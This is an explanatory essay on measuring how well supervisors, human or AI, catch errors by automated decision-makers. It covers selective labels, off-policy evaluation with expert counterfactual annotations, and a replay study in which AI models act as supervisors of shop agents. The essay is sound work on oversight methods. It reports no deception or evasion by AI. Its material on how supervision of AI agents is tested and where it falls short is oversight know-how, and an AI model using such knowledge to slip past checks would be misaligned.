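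This is strong evidence because the women were assigned to procedures at random, and because a missed cancer is usually found later even if the radiologist saw nothing wrong. But it is evidence about the whole procedure, not any one radiologist's judgement. An interval cancer also doesn't always mean that the screening was misread, since some tumours grow quickly after a screening that was correctly read as clear.

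The method is slow and needs a very large number of cases. Comparing about 175 interval cancers took more than 100,000 women and years of follow-up. After two years, a retailer that updated its refund agent every month would be about 24 versions past the one it was testing. Planted cases and second reviews are less conclusive, but they can produce results before the next update.

### When refused actions leave no outcome

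Unlike a missed cancer, a wrongly refused refund may never be discovered. Suppose supervisors approve 800 refunds and refuse 200, and the retailer later learns that 40 of the approved claims were false, so 95% of the approvals were right. If 120 of the refused customers were honest, only 840 of the 1,000 decisions (84%) were right, but the retailer has no record of the 120 wrongful refusals.

Researchers call it the selective labels problem when earlier decisions determine which cases have an observed outcome. In the hospital data of Elmer and colleagues, 620 of 2,391 patients recovered well enough to wake up and leave hospital, 340 had a clearly poor outcome, and the other 1,431 died in circumstances that left their chances of recovery unknown. The estimated share of patients who could recover is 26% if researchers treat all 1,431 deaths as proof that recovery was impossible, and 65% if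 they leave those patients out. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of what would have happened with continued treatment.

The mistake can also sustain itself, because doctors who expect a patient to die may withdraw life support, and the death then seems to confirm their forecast. In 913 of the 1,431 cases, at least one expert thought the patient had had at least a 1% chance of recovery, but in 1,228 cases every expert put the chance below 10%. The experts also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic.

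Such gaps affect any model trained on the records. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the experts' estimates to test models that predict recovery. Models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well could give very different probabilities for patients whose outcomes were unknown. Training their own model to match the experts on uncertain cases generally made it less accurate on the certain ones. The researchers treat the estimates as evidence of what experts believe, because nobody can check whether the estimates are right.

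The retailer could fill some of the gaps by paying a random one in twenty of the small claims that supervisors refuse, then asking for the broken kettles back and inspecting them. After 200 such payments, it could estimate the share of honest claims among those refused to within about 7 percentage points. If a kettle costs $40 and 80 of the 200 claims were false, the retailer would lose $3,200 on the false claims.

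This is fair to customers because the retailer bears the loss. Refusing a random sample of claims that supervisors had approved would be harder to defend, since honest customers would bear the loss so that the retailer could gather information. In a hospital, nobody could justify withdrawing life support at random from patients whose doctors wanted to continue, or imposing it at random on patients who had refused it. Random assignment was acceptable in the mammography trial because both procedures were reasonable ways to screen.

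Exceptions also provide little information about rare disasters. If one refused command in 10,000 would destroy a customer database, 200 exceptions would almost certainly not include such a command, and if they did, the database would be lost. If the retailer limits exceptions to small claims, they also will not show whether it treats large claims correctly.

Shen and colleagues describe earlier research that instead used differences between decision-makers. If software assigns claims to supervisors at random, lenient supervisors will approve some claims that stricter colleagues would have refused, and the retailer can see how those claims turn out. The retailer still learns nothing about claims that every supervisor would refuse.

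### Expert guesses about actions nobody took

A retailer also lacks outcomes when it wants to evaluate a new policy before using it. Off-policy evaluation estimates the new policy's value from records of what the old one did. Suppose the old refund agent refunded with probability 0.5, asked for a receipt with probability 0.3 and refused with probability 0.2, and a new version would do so with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

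A common method, importance sampling, weights each logged action by the new policy's probability of taking it divided by the old agent's. A logged request for a receipt counts 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.67 times, and a logged refund counts 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 times. The estimate is right on average if the probabilities are correct, but a few heavily weighted cases can make it unstable. The method can't evaluate actions the old agent never took, because the log contains no examples of them.

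Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, proposed adding counterfactual annotations to logged data. These are expert estimates of what another action would have led to in a logged case. When later decisions matter too, the annotation should estimate the action's value Q.

Adding these guesses to the records as if they were extra cases can distort the result. In an example from the paper, two situations are equally common, and every action earns 1 in one of them and 0 in the other, so any policy is worth 0.5. If an expert adds one correct guess for the better situation, the data contain two cases from it and one from the other, and the estimate rises to 2/3. Tang and Wiens avoid this by dividing each logged case's weight between the real result and the guesses attached to it, so the case still counts only once.

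They tested the method on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with guesses generated by software.

| Information used | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Logged results only | 0.113 |
| Accurate guesses added as extra cases | 0.128 |
| Accurate guesses with divided weights | 0.013 |
| Guesses that assume the old policy makes later decisions | 0.070 |
| The same guesses after a correction | 0.028 |

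The fourth row is probably closest to what real experts would provide. A doctor asked about a different treatment will tend to imagine it followed by the usual care, not by the care a new policy would choose.

### Correcting the guesses with logged results

Experts' guesses can also be wrong. Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, found that poor annotations can make an estimate worse than using none. They studied ways to add annotations to a doubly robust estimate, which starts with predictions and corrects them with logged results:

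estimate = average of [Σ π_new(a | s) g(s, a) + (π_new(b | s) / π_old(b | s)) × (r - g(s, b))]

The average runs over all logged cases. Here g is the predicted value of an action, b is the action the old policy took, and r is its result. The sum gives the new policy's predicted value. The remaining term is the prediction's error for the logged action, weighted by how much more or less often the new policy would take that action than the old policy would.

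Suppose an expert rates "refund now" at 5 instead of its true value of 2, but rates the other two actions correctly. Using the ratings as predictions gives (0.1 × 5) + (0.8 × 6) + (0.1 × -4) = 4.9. The table shows the correction, assuming the retailer records each claim's full later result and these results average to the true values.

| Action | Share of old decisions | Weight | Average result minus prediction | Correction |
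|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund now | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 - 5 = -3 | -0.3 |
| Ask for a receipt | 0.3 | 2.67 | 6 - 6 = 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0.2 | 0.5 | -4 - (-4) = 0 | 0 |

The estimate becomes 4.9 - 0.3 = 4.6, the new policy's true value. The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the recorded probabilities are right. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too.

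The retailer would need many claims to see this correction clearly. If seven in ten requests for a receipt have an outcome of 9 and the rest have an outcome of -1, the weight of 2.67 magnifies the differences between them. Even if all refunds and refusals had exactly average results, 1,000 logged claims would give a margin of error of about 0.4 either way, which is larger than the correction. About 2,000 claims would reduce the margin to 0.3.

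The correction also works only if the old agent has tried the action. If it had never refunded anyone, the log would contain no refund outcomes to correct the expert's 5, and the estimate would stay at 4.9. The retailer would need outcomes even if the guesses were better, because it couldn't otherwise tell that they were.

Mandyam and colleagues show that using the expert's guesses only to form the predictions leaves the estimate right on average, as long as the probabilities are known and the old policy has some chance of taking any action the new one would take. If the guesses also stand in for results in the correction, the expert's errors carry over into the estimate. In the refund example, some of the results used to check the 5 would then be the expert's own 5s.

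In simulations, guesses that were consistently too high or too low did more harm than guesses that merely varied. In a test on hospital records of potassium treatment, with 100 guesses from a language model, the version of the method that used guesses only for predictions had the smallest error. More guesses helped at first and then made little difference.

Later work has looked at where to get annotations and how many to collect. In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) had language models predict patients' blood test results after doses they had not received, then used a formula to turn each prediction into a score. The predictions helped most when the old and new treatment policies differed a lot, and adding more brought diminishing returns.

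Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived a rule for when one guess about an action is worth adding. If n is the number of logged results for the action used to form the prediction and σ² is the variance of those results, the first guess does no harm when

bias² ≤ (1 - π_old) × [(n + 1) / n × σ² - extra variance]

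The bias is the expert's average error, and the extra variance is how much more the guesses vary than real results do. Suppose refund results and the expert's guesses both have a standard deviation of 4, so there is no extra variance, and the expert has a bias of 3, which is 9 when squared. With 5 logged refunds, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 1.2 × 16 = 9.6, which is more than 9, so the expert is worth asking. With 10 logged refunds, it is 8.8, and the guess would make the estimate slightly worse.

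This rule covers one guess about one action. In other cases, guesses help only up to a certain number, only in a large batch, or not at all. When Xiang and colleagues chose which guesses to buy across many actions, the squared error was 21% lower in a simulated clinic and 11% lower in an education task than when they bought none. To apply the rule, a retailer must first estimate each expert's errors in a pilot, which again requires known answers.

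### Rerunning a decision with a different action

The most direct test is to return to the moment before a decision, take another action and see what happens. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) did this with AI agents that issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records in the simulated back office of an online shop. Software restored the exact state before a chosen step and replaced one action. The same agent then continued on its own, and a program checked whether the task ended correctly.

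An agent might succeed on a second attempt without any help, so the researchers also ran a placebo, in which the software restored the same state and repeated the agent's original action. They ran each version five times and calculated

causal repair = success rate with the new action - success rate with the original action

As a placebo, the researchers repeated the agent's own action at a random step, and the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo, they would have credited a supervisor with these recoveries.

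In one failed run, the agent had not sent a customer the correct email about compensation for late deliveries. Seven of the 13 AI models tested as supervisors wrote an email that led to success in all five reruns. The original led to success in one of five, so these models scored +80 points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier. None of its reruns succeeded, while the agent's original refund led to success in three of five, so the model scored -60. A reader could still have found that model's diagnosis plausible.

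Across 62 failed runs, the best model, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points, with a plausible range of 40 to 63. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Agreement between models would have been a poor substitute for this test, since GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models more often than any rival but ranked eighth on causal repair.

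The models in that test knew that each run had failed. In a live version, five models watched 87 runs, 25 of which were on course to succeed. They saw each irreversible action before it ran and could replace one action per run. GPT-6.1 Sol's repair score on the 62 failures fell from 45.2 points in hindsight to 30.6 live. Scores for the other three models that took both tests did not differ significantly. Auditing supervisors by having them explain known failures may therefore overstate how well some of them would prevent new ones.

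All these supervisors were AI models, so the scores do not measure how well people would do. People could use the same rerunning software and choose a replacement action from the same list, but the workload would be much harder to manage. The written record of a failed run averaged about 14,000 tokens, which might take a person 45 minutes to read. In the live test, each run had 17 decision points on average, so 87 runs could require almost 1,500 decisions from each supervisor, or about 25 hours at a minute each.

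A realistic test would also need far fewer failures. More than 70% of the runs in the live test were heading for failure, which would make people more watchful, as the high share of cancers seems to have done with the radiologists. If one run in 100 failed, researchers would need 6,200 runs to include 62 failures. They could give 310 people 20 runs each, and only about one person in five would see a failure. The participants should use their normal approval screen and have other work to do, to reproduce the fatigue and hurry of real approvals.

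Rerunning the kettle claim would also require a simulated customer, because the value of asking for a receipt depends on how the customer responds. The agents in *ReplayRCA* worked from records and could not ask anyone questions. If the simulated customers were too patient, the reruns would overestimate the value of asking. The retailer could check the simulation with a small trial on cheap items, where refunding and asking are both acceptable. It would randomly assign real claims to a refund or a receipt request, follow the customers for a year, and compare the results with the reruns' predictions.
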